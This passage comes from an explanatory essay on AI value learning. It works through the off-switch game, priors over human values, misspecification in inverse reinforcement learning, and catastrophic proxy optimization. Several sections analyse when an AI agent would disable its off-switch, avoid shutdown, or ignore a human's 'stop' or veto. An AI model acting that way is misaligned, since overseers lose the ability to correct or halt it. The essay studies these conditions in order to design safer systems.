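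Answers can also be wrong. Suppose each one has an independent 10% chance of error. The agent asks one more question, which lowers its utility by 0.5. With probability 0.82 the answer is yes, which lowers the probability of B to 1.2% and raises the expected value of Build to 9.27. Another question would then add only about 0.42 on average, even counting the option to keep asking. That is less than the 0.5 the agent would lose by asking, so it builds. This is the right choice by its own standard, but it still carries a 1.2% chance of −50.

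Demski's worry about hypotheses that no obtainable evidence can tell apart remains even if asking questions has no downside. If A and B are such a pair, the agent is as uncertain between them after asking as it was before, and it then builds.

### The off-switch

One way of asking is to let a human stop the agent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that is uncertain how much an action is worth to a human, a value called U. The robot can act at once, which gives the human U; switch itself off, which gives 0; or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

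A rational human allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore gives U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is never worse than acting or switching off. If the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative, waiting has a strictly higher expected value than either alternative. The robot has a reason to keep its off-switch because the human's decision gives it information about its goal.

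Neth uses the example of a robot that may book an expensive hotel for someone. If the robot thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. The robot still asks, but the advantage of asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

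The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to U) − |μ| × (the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

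The robot waits when it is very uncertain and the human is a good judge, but not when it is confident and the human is erratic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will preserve its off-switch only if it is uncertain.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

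Neth replies that even a small chance of a misleading answer can remove the incentive. People lie about what they want, deceive themselves and get misheard. In the second hotel example, if the human's answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the robot books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. In Hold/Build, the agent would defer to a person who was wrong up to 39% of the time, because the stakes under B are high and B is fairly likely. If the probability of B were 1%, the agent would defer only to someone who was wrong less than about 5% of the time.

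Neth also separates deferring from learning. In the hotel example, a robot that expects a 2% error rate is willing to hear the answer, but it will book the hotel regardless. Good's theorem gives it a reason to listen but not to obey. Neth thinks this matters most for permanent changes, such as the sky turning orange because of a plan to stop climate change, since a single failure to defer could be enough to cause one.

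A robot may not defer even to a perfectly rational human if it knows things the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because the human is deciding on limited information. More communication never lowers the value they can achieve together, but a limited amount of it can make the robot defer less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their original off-switch model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more information and then decide for itself.

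Whether any of this is dangerous depends on the robot's prior. If the prior is sensible, a robot that ignores a mistaken "no" may be doing what the human really wants. A robot with a strange prior makes the same calculation and ignores a correct "no". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot that accepts correction even though nobody can write down the right reward function. Neth argues that writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard, and that designers have to do so once answers can mislead.

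## What would make a prior over human values correct

Neth's comparison assumes that there is a right prior over human values. For a loaded die, the right prior is easy to define, since each face comes up with some frequency and the prior should match it. Values have no obvious frequencies, and people who call a prior over them "correct" can mean several things. They may mean that it matches the process that produced the values, the designers' beliefs, or what an ideal reasoner would believe. Or they may mean only that it is calibrated, or that it gives the true values some weight.

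### A process that produces values

The *AISC team report* treats the die as the simplest case of what it calls an ideal belief distribution, one that the world actually samples from and whose probabilities the agent knows. If human values and the evidence were generated this way, the proof that there is no predictable disappointment would apply to the real world. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski grants that this would eliminate every type of Goodhart failure, because the distribution would already account for extreme cases and adversaries.

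An agent can come close to this if it serves many people. Suppose a company sells a million household robots, and 90% of the owners have values A and 10% have values B. A robot that assigns these odds to a new owner's values has a prior that matches a real frequency. If every robot chooses Build, the owners get 4 on average, although 100,000 of them get −50.

An agent that acts for humanity as a whole has only one set of values to learn, so there is no population for its prior to match. Demski also objects, more generally, that an agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so the world is far more complicated than any distribution the agent can write down. Some of what ought to count as evidence will therefore always be missing.

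### Somebody's beliefs

A prior could instead match the designers' own credences. The agent would then choose what the designers would choose if they had the agent's evidence and could do the calculation. Demski accepts that this too would justify maximizing expected value. But the agent would also copy any false beliefs the designers hold, so this prior would not protect anyone from their mistakes.

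Matching the designers' beliefs is also hard. Demski doubts that any real system would represent its designers' precise beliefs, or that people have precise beliefs to represent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) surveys evidence that people's judgments of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions. So the credences the designers write down will depend partly on the method used to elicit them.

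The designers may also forget to include things they know in the prior. The *AISC team report* suggests that the prior has to capture all their knowledge of where the proxy might stop tracking the true values, including rules like "don't kill people". The designers might put B at 0.2 if asked about this plan, while the prior they wrote leads the agent to put it at 0.1. The agent will then build, even though the designers would value building at −2.

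Using an ideal reasoner's prior would remove the designers' mistakes. The AI Safety Camp team defines its ideal distribution as one that an agent reaches by Bayesian updating from a well-specified prior, using all the explicit and implicit knowledge available to it. But this definition doesn't explain what makes the starting prior well-specified. The team says it is confused about what characterizes the ideal distribution and whether there is only one. If there can be two, one ideal reasoner might assign 0.1 to B and build while another assigns 0.2 and holds, without either making a mistake.

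Armstrong and Mindermann show that favoring simple hypotheses, a popular way to choose a neutral prior, doesn't work for human values, for reasons related to the likelihood.

### Calibration

An agent is calibrated if its estimates match what happens on average. Demski considers a function from the value an agent expects to the average value observed. As the agent learns, this function should approach the line where the two are equal. In his example, options with an estimate above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner corrects those estimates downward and chooses something with an estimate of about 0.989 instead. The correction uses only the track record, so nobody has to say what the probabilities mean.

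In general, a Bayesian agent is calibrated only if the truth is among its hypotheses. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a person. Either the person likes its plans and approves 70% of them, or the person dislikes its plans and approves 30%. In fact the person approves half, because they like one kind of plan and dislike another, and neither hypothesis distinguishes the two kinds.

Each approval multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 7/3, and each refusal divides them by 7/3. After 100 plans, there is about a 62% chance that the agent is more than 99% sure of one of the two hypotheses. Which one it favors depends on a few chance answers and will keep changing as more arrive. Most of the time the agent will forecast close to 70% or close to 30% approval, while the person continues to approve half the plans.

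More evidence doesn't help here. A calibrated learner would notice if its 70% forecasts came true only half the time, and would adjust them. Demski points out that this kind of correction to the agent's overall scores is hard to express as another hypothesis about the data, so calibrated learning may not be Bayesian. His example is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical statements, which has good calibration properties but no satisfying Bayesian treatment so far.

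Calibration would remove much of the predictable disappointment, but the learner only becomes calibrated eventually, so its estimates can still be badly wrong in ranges it has rarely encountered. A hard search tends to end up in those ranges. Calibration also doesn't ensure good choices. In Yudkowsky's example of five options worth 10 and five worth −20, an agent that valued all ten at −5 would be perfectly calibrated but have no basis for choosing among them.

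The bigger problem for values is that the agent has to see how its choices turned out. It can observe whether people approve of a plan, but not what the plan was worth under their true values. It can therefore become perfectly calibrated about approval while remaining wrong about value. The AI Safety Camp team also warns that an agent may have no reliable way to update its beliefs about values after deployment.

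A commenter on Demski's post used "calibrated" in a different sense, for a system that recognizes an unfamiliar situation, reports wide uncertainty and sees that asking its overseer would be valuable. Demski calls this "knows what it knows" learning. Such a learner avoids making claims when it has too little evidence, whereas a calibrated one corrects its habitual over- or underconfidence. The commenter's version seems more useful before a drastic step. But once an expected-value maximizer has nothing left to ask, it treats a very uncertain option with an expected value of 4 exactly like an option certain to be worth 4.

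### Some weight on the truth

In the weakest sense, a prior is correct if it gives the true values a probability above zero. This condition is called realizability. A broad prior seems to satisfy it easily, and evidence can make up for a low starting probability. If the true hypothesis starts at one in a million and each piece of evidence is twice as likely under it as under any rival, 20 pieces bring it to about even odds and 27 bring it above 99%.

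Demski considers the argument that a sufficiently broad prior should be safe because a prior can only do harm by giving the truth too little weight. One problem is the trading between hypotheses described earlier, which can sacrifice the true values entirely if their probability is below one half. The argument also assumes that evidence can distinguish the truth from competing hypotheses, which is doubtful for human values.

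It also assumes that there is a true utility function to give weight to. Demski asks why anyone should think that a "true" utility function captures our preferences, and why the agent's hypotheses should explicitly represent it even if it exists. If it exists but the hypotheses omit it, he sees no clear guarantee about how well the agent will do. If it doesn't exist, a column headed "worth under the true values" would have no entries, and it isn't clear how to ask how well the agent is doing.

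This doubt arises for anyone with the circular preferences described earlier, because no utility function represents those preferences. Designers could still choose a utility function that fits the person tolerably well, but several would fit about equally well, and nothing about the person would make one of them the true one.

### Why the likelihood has to be right too

Suppose the designers do have the right prior, with even odds on A and B. The agent in the Hold/Build example assumed that people approve the small version of the plan with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Suppose that people under B actually approve half the time, because the small version doesn't show them what they would object to. After a yes, the probability of B should be 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.36, and Build is worth about −11. The agent still calculates that B has probability 0.1 and Build is worth 4, so it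 builds. It has the right prior and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its model of how people answer is wrong.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do, need a model of this kind for every inference. The usual one is called Boltzmann rationality. If two options are worth r₁ and r₂ to a person, the person picks the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂))),

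where β measures how reliably they choose the better option. With β = 1, someone picks an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 2 about 88% of the time. Training from human feedback normally uses a fixed β, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that this treats people's mistakes as uniform random noise. A systematic bias then looks like a preference.

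Some mistakes in the model are harmless. Someone who picks an option 73% of the time might value it 1 more than the alternative with β = 1, or 2 more with β = 0.5. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a wrong β leaves the inferred ranking of policies intact because it only rescales the reward.

That is reassuring if the agent has a single hypothesis, but less so if it averages several, because rescaling one hypothesis changes how much it counts in the average. If the agent doubled every value under A, it would build as long as the probability of B was below 0.26, compared with 0.15 in the original table.

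Other mistakes are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, meaning how much less a person cares about later rewards, can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For example, suppose a room gives a person a reward of 90 on entering and a penalty of 100 on leaving one turn later. A person who discounts each turn by 10% counts the penalty as 90, so the room makes no difference to them. An observer who assumes this rate could add a thousand copies of this pattern to the inferred reward without changing any prediction. But if the person really discounts by 9%, the penalty counts as 91, and each added copy is a reason to avoid the room.

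Skalse and Abate find the same problem with small errors in the assumed effects of actions and with small changes in the observed behavior. Their results concern what an inference can guarantee, so a particular inference may still be accurate. They suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, but this again requires realizability, since the true reward function must be among those that remain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions for how far behavior can depart from each standard model before the inferences fail.

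Even a correct model can leave out what the agent needs to know. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still learning to act well. If an observer can assume only that the person's average shortfall from the best behavior approaches zero over time, the observer can learn which action the person prefers in each situation but nothing else about their preferences. From someone who settles on Hold, it would learn that Hold is better than Build, but not whether Build is worth 0.9 or −50, and the expected value depends on that.

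### One behavior, two explanations

A small case shows how far values and errors can stand in for each other. Somebody has a cake in the kitchen every evening, and over 30 evenings eats some on 27 of them. An agent considers two explanations:

| Explanation | What the person wants | How they err | Chance of eating cake on a given evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | To eat cake | Fails to do what they want one time in ten | 0.9 |
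| Temptation | To stop eating cake | Fails to do what they want nine times in ten | 0.9 |

Both explanations give any sequence of evenings the same probability, so Bayes' rule does not change the odds between them. Suppose ordering more cake is worth 1 to a person who enjoys it and −2 to one who is trying to stop, and not ordering is worth 0. The agent orders if it thinks the probability that the person enjoys the cake is above two thirds. Even after 3,000 evenings, whether it orders depends entirely on its prior.

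The agent could look for other kinds of evidence, for example by asking the person, who might say they wish they could stop. But someone who enjoys cake and thinks people expect this remark would say the same thing. The remark is evidence of temptation only if the agent also assumes something about when people say what they mean.

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as whatever turns a person's values into actions, mistakes included, and prove that for any behavior and any values there is a planner that connects them. They assume that the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data wouldn't help. To compute how probable a behavior is under some values, the agent has to average over planners, so somebody must first specify how probable each planner is. Without assumptions about planners, whatever the agent does, there are some values under which its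 shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that favoring simple explanations doesn't help here, though it usually weakens results like this. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If a planner and a set of values fit a person's behavior, reversing both gives a person who wants the opposite and plans as if to get the opposite of what they want. This explanation fits equally well, and its program needs only a few extra instructions. Enjoyment and temptation are reversals of each other in this way.

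Some absurd explanations are even simpler. One is that the person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly. Stating either one takes little more than a description of the behavior.

A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases, which are full of detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include the size of that difference. So the simplicity prior would favor the absurd explanations.

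Their proof covers the reversed and absurd explanations, assuming a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that every sensible explanation is more complicated, and support this with qualitative arguments. But the reversed explanation alone is enough to cause trouble, since an agent that gave it a probability of one half would not know whether to help or hinder.

People nevertheless guess each other's wishes all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about values and rationality that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. One example would be that people seldom fail nine times out of ten. This assumption favors the explanation that the person enjoys the cake, but it would probably be wrong about a smoker who has tried to quit every year for a decade.

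Inferring preferences from behavior can work well under reasonable assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) notes that many reward functions can explain the same behavior, a problem economists and machine learning researchers still share. It also describes a system that learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Travelers mostly know the roads they use and want to reach their destination, so it is fairly safe to assume that their choices reflect their preferences. Choices that involve unfamiliar things, or that people regret, are harder to interpret.

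An observer can sometimes do better by intervening. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail, and who learns from the results. Suppose the user overlooks half of all successes. An option that works 80% of the time will seem to work 40% of the time, and the user will behave exactly like someone who sees every success and whose option works 40% of the time. An agent that could replace the option with one that works 60% of the time would need to know whether the true rate was 80% or 40%. But if it sees only the user's choices, its odds on the two cases will never move from the prior.

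Biechy and colleagues then let the observer make an option fail on purpose. This exposes a user with confirmation bias, who explains away the failures of an option they already trust and keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart reliably. Making an option fail doesn't expose the user who overlooks successes, because that user notices failures as well as anybody. Biechy and colleagues haven't tried the method on people, and they think 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive. Their guarantees also hold only if the observer has considered the user's kind of bias.

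### V, T and U

So far, "the truth" has meant the true values. But an agent learns about its designers' formal definition of those values, which can be wrong, as in Yudkowsky's heroin example. Arbital's page on Goodhart's curse therefore distinguishes V, the true values; T, the formal target, which the designers specify in the hope that it means V; and U, the agent's current estimate of T, which may be a probability distribution over what T could be.

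Learning brings U closer to T but doesn't bring T closer to V. Suppose the designers define T as the rating people would give a result after reading a one-page summary of it. Build has a side effect that the summary would leave out, so T gives it 10 while V gives it −50. At first the agent doesn't know how people would rate Build, so it asks before acting. Later it learns to predict ratings very well and becomes correctly certain that T gives Build 10. It then builds, expecting a value of 10, but the true value is −50.

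The agent's beliefs about T may have been correct in any of the ways described above. Its prior gave the right hypothesis about T some weight, the evidence confirmed that hypothesis, and its forecasts of ratings were calibrated. As measured by T, the outcome is no worse than the agent expected.

In the heroin example, as here, the agent stayed out of trouble because its early uncertainty about T happened to cover the region where T was wrong about V. Designers who rely on an agent's moral uncertainty are hoping that it will be unsure about T wherever T differs from V. Yudkowsky expects a wide search to find the places where this doesn't hold, either because the agent underestimates its own uncertainty or because T is clear there but wrong.

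Yudkowsky also considers keeping the agent permanently uncertain by choosing a target T that even a superintelligence could never pin down. But if no evidence can settle what T is, human behavior isn't strong evidence about it either, and the agent will again have little reason to listen to people shouting "stop!" The designers could instead make the agent so uncertain and risk-averse that it avoids every region where V might be low. He worries that it might then never act. Or the programmers might tire of its caution and disable that caution for cases that seem safe, and the search would then exploit whatever they had overlooked in defining those cases.

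### Values defined by a process

Armstrong's reply to Demski closes the gap between T and V differently. He defines the desired utility function by a constructive process, which starts from observations of people and applies normative assumptions that determine how each observation changes the estimated values. The correct values are whatever this process would produce, so they are among the possibilities by definition, provided the set of possible utility functions leaves none out. Armstrong therefore gets realizability without having to find a utility function hidden inside people.

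Armstrong's approach also answers some of Demski's doubts about whether a true utility function exists, because it doesn't need one to exist beforehand. It also fits the result about planners, because if observation can't separate values from errors, designers have to supply the missing assumptions anyway, and Armstrong's process makes them explicit.

If the process defines the true values, nothing it produces can be a mistake. But if it concluded that people should be fed heroin, the designers would surely want to call that a mistake, and they could do so only by appealing to some other standard. Armstrong can include part of that standard in the process, since people have preferences about their own preferences, which he calls meta-preferences. He adds that these are conditional, so designers don't need to foresee every problem, only to define something that would detect one when it came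 up.

People's answers vary with the order of the questions, and their answers about meta-preferences may too. Asking the same questions in a different order might therefore construct different values. The designers would have to choose an order, and their choice would determine what "correct" means. Armstrong has acknowledged that some human uncertainty may be impossible to include in the agent's model because it is currently unimaginable.

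Demski's intuition at the time was that methods that don't assume realizability would lead to a more robust construction. They wouldn't require an enormous set of hypotheses, and they seemed to him closer to the truth that people "don't really have a utility function, not exactly". He also said he hadn't fully absorbed Armstrong's point and might change his mind.

### Covering the vetoes

The commenter who argued for asking first wanted every plan that the true values rule out to be ruled out by some hypothesis as well. This is a weaker condition than realizability, because a hypothesis can rule out a plan for the wrong reason. Suppose the true values rule out Build because it would ruin a river, and none of the agent's hypotheses mention rivers. Hypothesis B rules it out because it would destroy a forest. The agent then has a reason to avoid Build, although B is wrong about why it is bad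 and perhaps about much else.

Demski agreed that this condition seemed possible and interesting to formalize. Since an expected-value maximizer can override a veto, the agent also needs a rule to enforce the veto. The commenter suggested blocking any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some utility threshold. If the threshold is above −50, this rule blocks Build with B at 0.1 but not with B at 0.04. The commenter thought the rule inelegant because somebody has to choose both the 5% and the threshold.

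The agent also needs a way to come up with the vetoes. The commenter imagines caring for a pet alien that can say little about what it likes. Before trying an unusual idea that should delight the alien, a careful owner would try to think of a hypothesis that fits everything observed so far but under which the idea would kill the alien. If the owner found one, they would ask more questions first.

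If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, an owner who is willing to consider any kind of error in the alien's behavior will always find one. Some hypothesis that fits the data will also imply that leaving the alien alone kills it. If every such hypothesis could rule out an action, the agent could neither build nor hold off. So the agent still needs a prior to decide which objections to take seriously, and that prior has to include assumptions about how people make mistakes.

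## How much an incorrect prior costs when the agent searches widely

Any prior that designers write for a real agent will probably be somewhat wrong, because it has to include guesses about how people make mistakes. A small error might do very little harm, but an agent that searches widely might find the plans where the error matters most.

### The mixture as another proxy

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski first argues that an agent uncertain about value still maximizes a single function, the weighted average of its candidate value functions. Goodhart's law suggests that optimizing hard for a function that is only roughly right is unsafe, and a weighted average of such functions is also only roughly right. Demski allows that the average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization pressure, but he suspects that enough pressure would make it fail about as badly.

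He calls this a loose intuition, and a commenter gave a reason to doubt it. Suppose an AI system is certain that human goals consist entirely of endorphins, so it fills the universe with drugged rats. If it instead gave half the weight to the hypothesis that the goal is what people actually think of as happiness, it would look for something that satisfies both hypotheses. Happy people also have plenty of endorphins, so the system would prefer them unless the rats were much more efficient at producing endorphins. The commenter conceded that no weighting prevents failure if the set of hypotheses is bad enough.

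The *AISC team report* describes the problem in terms of beliefs. An agent should maximize expected value under the ideal belief distribution, but it has only an estimate of that distribution, so the expected value it maximizes is a proxy for the ideal one. The team calls the result a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent could try to correct for this by forming beliefs about how far its estimate is from the ideal, but those beliefs would be estimates too, which leads to a third level, and so on.

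The team doubts that the extra levels help. The original estimate was supposed to contain everything the agent knew, so a further level can improve it only if the agent made it badly. For a single choice, the extra level also reduces to an ordinary probability for each hypothesis, and the agent will maximize the resulting mixture just as hard.

### A limit on the loss

We can calculate how much expected value an agent loses by acting on wrong estimates. Suppose its estimate of each action's expected value is off by at most e, whether because of wrong beliefs or calculation errors. Suppose also that the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, but a different action has the highest true expected value.

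1. The best action's estimate is at most e below its correct expected value.
2. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best action's estimate.
3. The pick's correct expected value is at most e below its own estimate.

So the pick is worth at most 2e less than the best action.

We can bound e using the total variation distance, d, between the agent's beliefs and the correct distribution. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of hypotheses. Moving a share d of the probability between hypotheses is enough to turn one distribution into the other. If all utilities lie within a range R, this changes the expected value of any action by at most dR. So e is at most dR, and the avoidable loss is at most 2dR.

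In the Hold/Build example, suppose the agent gives B a probability of 0.1 when the correct probability is 0.2. Then d is 0.1, R is 60 (from −50 to 10), and the limit is 12. The agent chooses Build, which is worth −2, over Hold, which is worth 1, so it loses only 3. It overestimates Build by 6, the maximum for this d and R, but it estimates Hold correctly and thinks Build is ahead by just 3. If the correct probability of B were 0.15 or less, the mistake would cause no loss, because Build would still be at least as good as Hold.

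The loss reaches 12 only when the agent overestimates one action and underestimates the other. Suppose Hold is replaced with an action worth −50 under A and 10 under B, and the agent gives B a probability of 0.5 when the correct probability is 0.6. The agent then values both actions at −20. If it picks Build, it gets −26 on average, which is 12 less than the −14 it would have got from the other action.

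The formula doesn't include the number of actions, so if the range is fixed, an agent that compares a billion plans has the same limit as one that compares two, although it is more likely to come close to that limit. A wider search is more dangerous when it also finds plans with more extreme results. Suppose again that the agent can carry out the plan at any size, with gains and losses in proportion.

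| Largest available plan (Build = 1) | Agent's estimate | Correct expected value | Avoidable loss | Limit (2dR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 40 | −20 | 21 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | −2,000 | 2,001 | 12,000 |

The error in the agent's beliefs is the same in every row. An agent with correct beliefs would hold in all three cases and lose nothing.

Designers could limit the range by scoring every outcome between 0 and 1. If d were 0.01, the agent would lose at most 0.02, however hard it searched. That partly answers Demski, since the mixture wouldn't break down as badly as an arbitrary proxy. But if the scale has to include futures vastly better than the present, today's world might score only 0.01, and a loss of 0.02 could exceed the value of everything people now have.

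The distance d has to be small after the agent has seen the evidence, and evidence can magnify a tiny error in the prior. Suppose the correct prior gives some hypothesis C a probability of 0.001 and the agent leaves it out. If the agent then sees something a thousand times as likely under C as under the other hypotheses, C's probability should rise to about one half, but the agent still gives it none. According to the correct prior, this happens only about one time in 500. Averaged over everything the agent might see, the loss is still at most 2 × 0.001 × R, provided that the likelihoods are right. But if C is true, the expected loss can be much larger than that average.

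Total variation also treats a slightly wrong hypothesis as an entirely different one. If every hypothesis on the agent's list is slightly wrong, which is the case Demski describes, d is 1 and the limit is useless. We can repair the formula if each hypothesis's value for any plan is off by at most h. The estimates are then off by at most dR + h, and the loss is at most 2dR + 2h. However, h has to bound the error on every plan the agent might consider, including plans nobody has checked.

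### Errors that a test would miss

Suppose an agent can choose among a million plans and correctly estimates the value of all but one. It values that one at 1,000, more than any other plan, but the plan is really worth −50. If the agent compares 1,000 random plans, there is a 0.1% chance that the bad one is among them. If it compares all million, it will always choose the bad one.

In *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, Leo Cymbalista, Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and a colleague at Dovetail Research suppose that training guarantees some similarity between human values and an agent's values, and ask what happens as the agent optimizes without limit. In one version, the two value functions may differ by more than a small tolerance only on a small share of possible states. They prove that however small the tolerance and the share, some agent meets this condition and still drives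 human value to its minimum. Their example adds a very thin spike to the agent's values at the state people like least.

The simplest example has two trains approaching a junction with two switches. People value the four settings of the switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting causes a crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three settings but values the crash at 1, so it causes the crash.

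They acknowledge that the spike isn't a natural function for training to produce, and that they have shown only that such agents exist, not how likely they are. They also agree that a guarantee of closeness at *every* state, which e and h require, would exclude the worst agents, but they think it is infeasible because a change at a single point can break it.

A mixture offers some protection against spikes. Take ten equally probable hypotheses, all scored from 0 to 1, and suppose each is correct except for one spike. If the spikes are in different places, each raises the mixture by at most 0.1, so the agent loses at most 0.1. If they are all in the same place, the agent could lose up to 1. The mixture is much safer than its parts only if the hypotheses make different mistakes, and hypotheses learned from the same people by the same method may well make the same ones.

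### Wrong weights and missing variables

Armstrong thinks designers can safely be imprecise about some parts of the mixture but not others. He sorts variables into three kinds: those that simply add value, those that are necessary for anything to have value, and those that become disastrous if they fall below zero, like a measure of suffering. The agent has a list of candidates for each kind but doesn't know which of them matter. If the designers misjudge how many matter, each part of the mixture is off by a constant factor, which he expects to do little harm.

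We can check this with his penalty for a disastrous variable. At level v, the penalty is e^(−v), where e is now the mathematical constant, times the probability that the variable matters. Suppose the agent gains 1 elsewhere for each unit it lowers the variable. It stops when, by its own estimate, lowering the variable further would add more to the penalty than it gains. If its probability is too low by a factor of k, it goes ln k units too far, for a net loss of k − 1 − ln k.

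| Agent's probability that the variable matters | Units too far | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Half what it should be | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A tenth | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| A hundredth | 4.6 | 94 |
| Zero (variable omitted) | As far as possible | No limit |

An agent whose probability is wrong by a factor of two loses less than a third of a unit, even though the range of utilities is unlimited and 2dR therefore sets no limit on the loss. The penalty rises so steeply that even an agent with the wrong probability soon stops. But an error by a factor of a hundred causes a large loss, and the loss is unlimited if the agent ignores the variable.

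Armstrong warns that putting a variable in the wrong category does the same kind of damage as forgetting it. If conscious minds are necessary for anything to have value, but the agent counts them as one valuable thing among many, it may eliminate them all to get more of the others and reduce the true value to zero.

This tolerance depends on steep penalties. In the Hold/Build example with plans of any size, value is proportional to size, and giving B half its correct probability was enough to move the agent from holding to the biggest plan available. The Dovetail group proves a more general result. Suppose an agent's values increase with every attribute people care about, but it may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Some such agent will choose the outcome people like least among those in which no attribute can rise without another falling.

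In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients, serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. This doesn't contradict Armstrong, because the theorem puts no limit on how wrong the rates are.

### Features that no hypothesis mentions

The best-known result on omitted variables comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They model a world with limited resources and several attributes that people want more of. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. They prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute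 in the proxy.

One example of the model is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

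Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, the other two attributes start at 6 each, and no attribute can go below 0. The starting total is 16. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement ends with each of them at about 7.1 and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

The theorem covers a mixture only if every hypothesis with a positive weight omits the same attribute. If even one includes it, the mixture also increases with that attribute. In the recommendation example, suppose diversity and well-being matter, but the agent is sure only that revenue and engagement do and assigns some probability to the other two mattering as well.

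| Probability that diversity and well-being matter | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

An agent that gives them a probability of 0.5 loses only 1 of the possible 20. An agent that gives them 0.1 does better than one that ignores them, but still ends below the 16 it started with.

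Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy can push true utility below any level, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least u is compact. Roughly, nobody can keep moving in one direction forever without either running out of resources or dropping below u.

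Neth argues that the proviso weakens the theorem as an explanation of why proxies fail, because attributes often can't fall that far. In one of his examples, a world has two features, each at 2, for a total value of 4. An agent that maximizes only one feature raises it to about 4.25 and drives the other to 0, so the total value rises slightly. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can obviously do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

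He proposes a different condition, which he calls Actual Balance. Some feature that the proxy omits must be above its minimum now, and every state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the present. If both hold, optimizing the proxy eventually makes the world worse than it is now. This condition is more plausible for the real world than compactness, but optimizing a proxy can do harm without it. The recommendation system doesn't meet the condition, because a state with no diversity could still have a utility of 17.3, above the present 16. Optimizing the proxy nevertheless eliminates both omitted attributes and lowers utility to 14.1.

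Neth stresses that these results describe only the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as the world changes, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most and least at the margin. Neth replies that this requires designers to measure everything they care about, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

### How much information a safe objective needs

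Marklund and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They ask how much the designers must tell an agent about their preferences to keep its average performance above the catastrophe threshold. Information is measurable in bits, and they prove that the number needed is at least

(1 / attainability) × (a term that grows as good outcomes become rarer).

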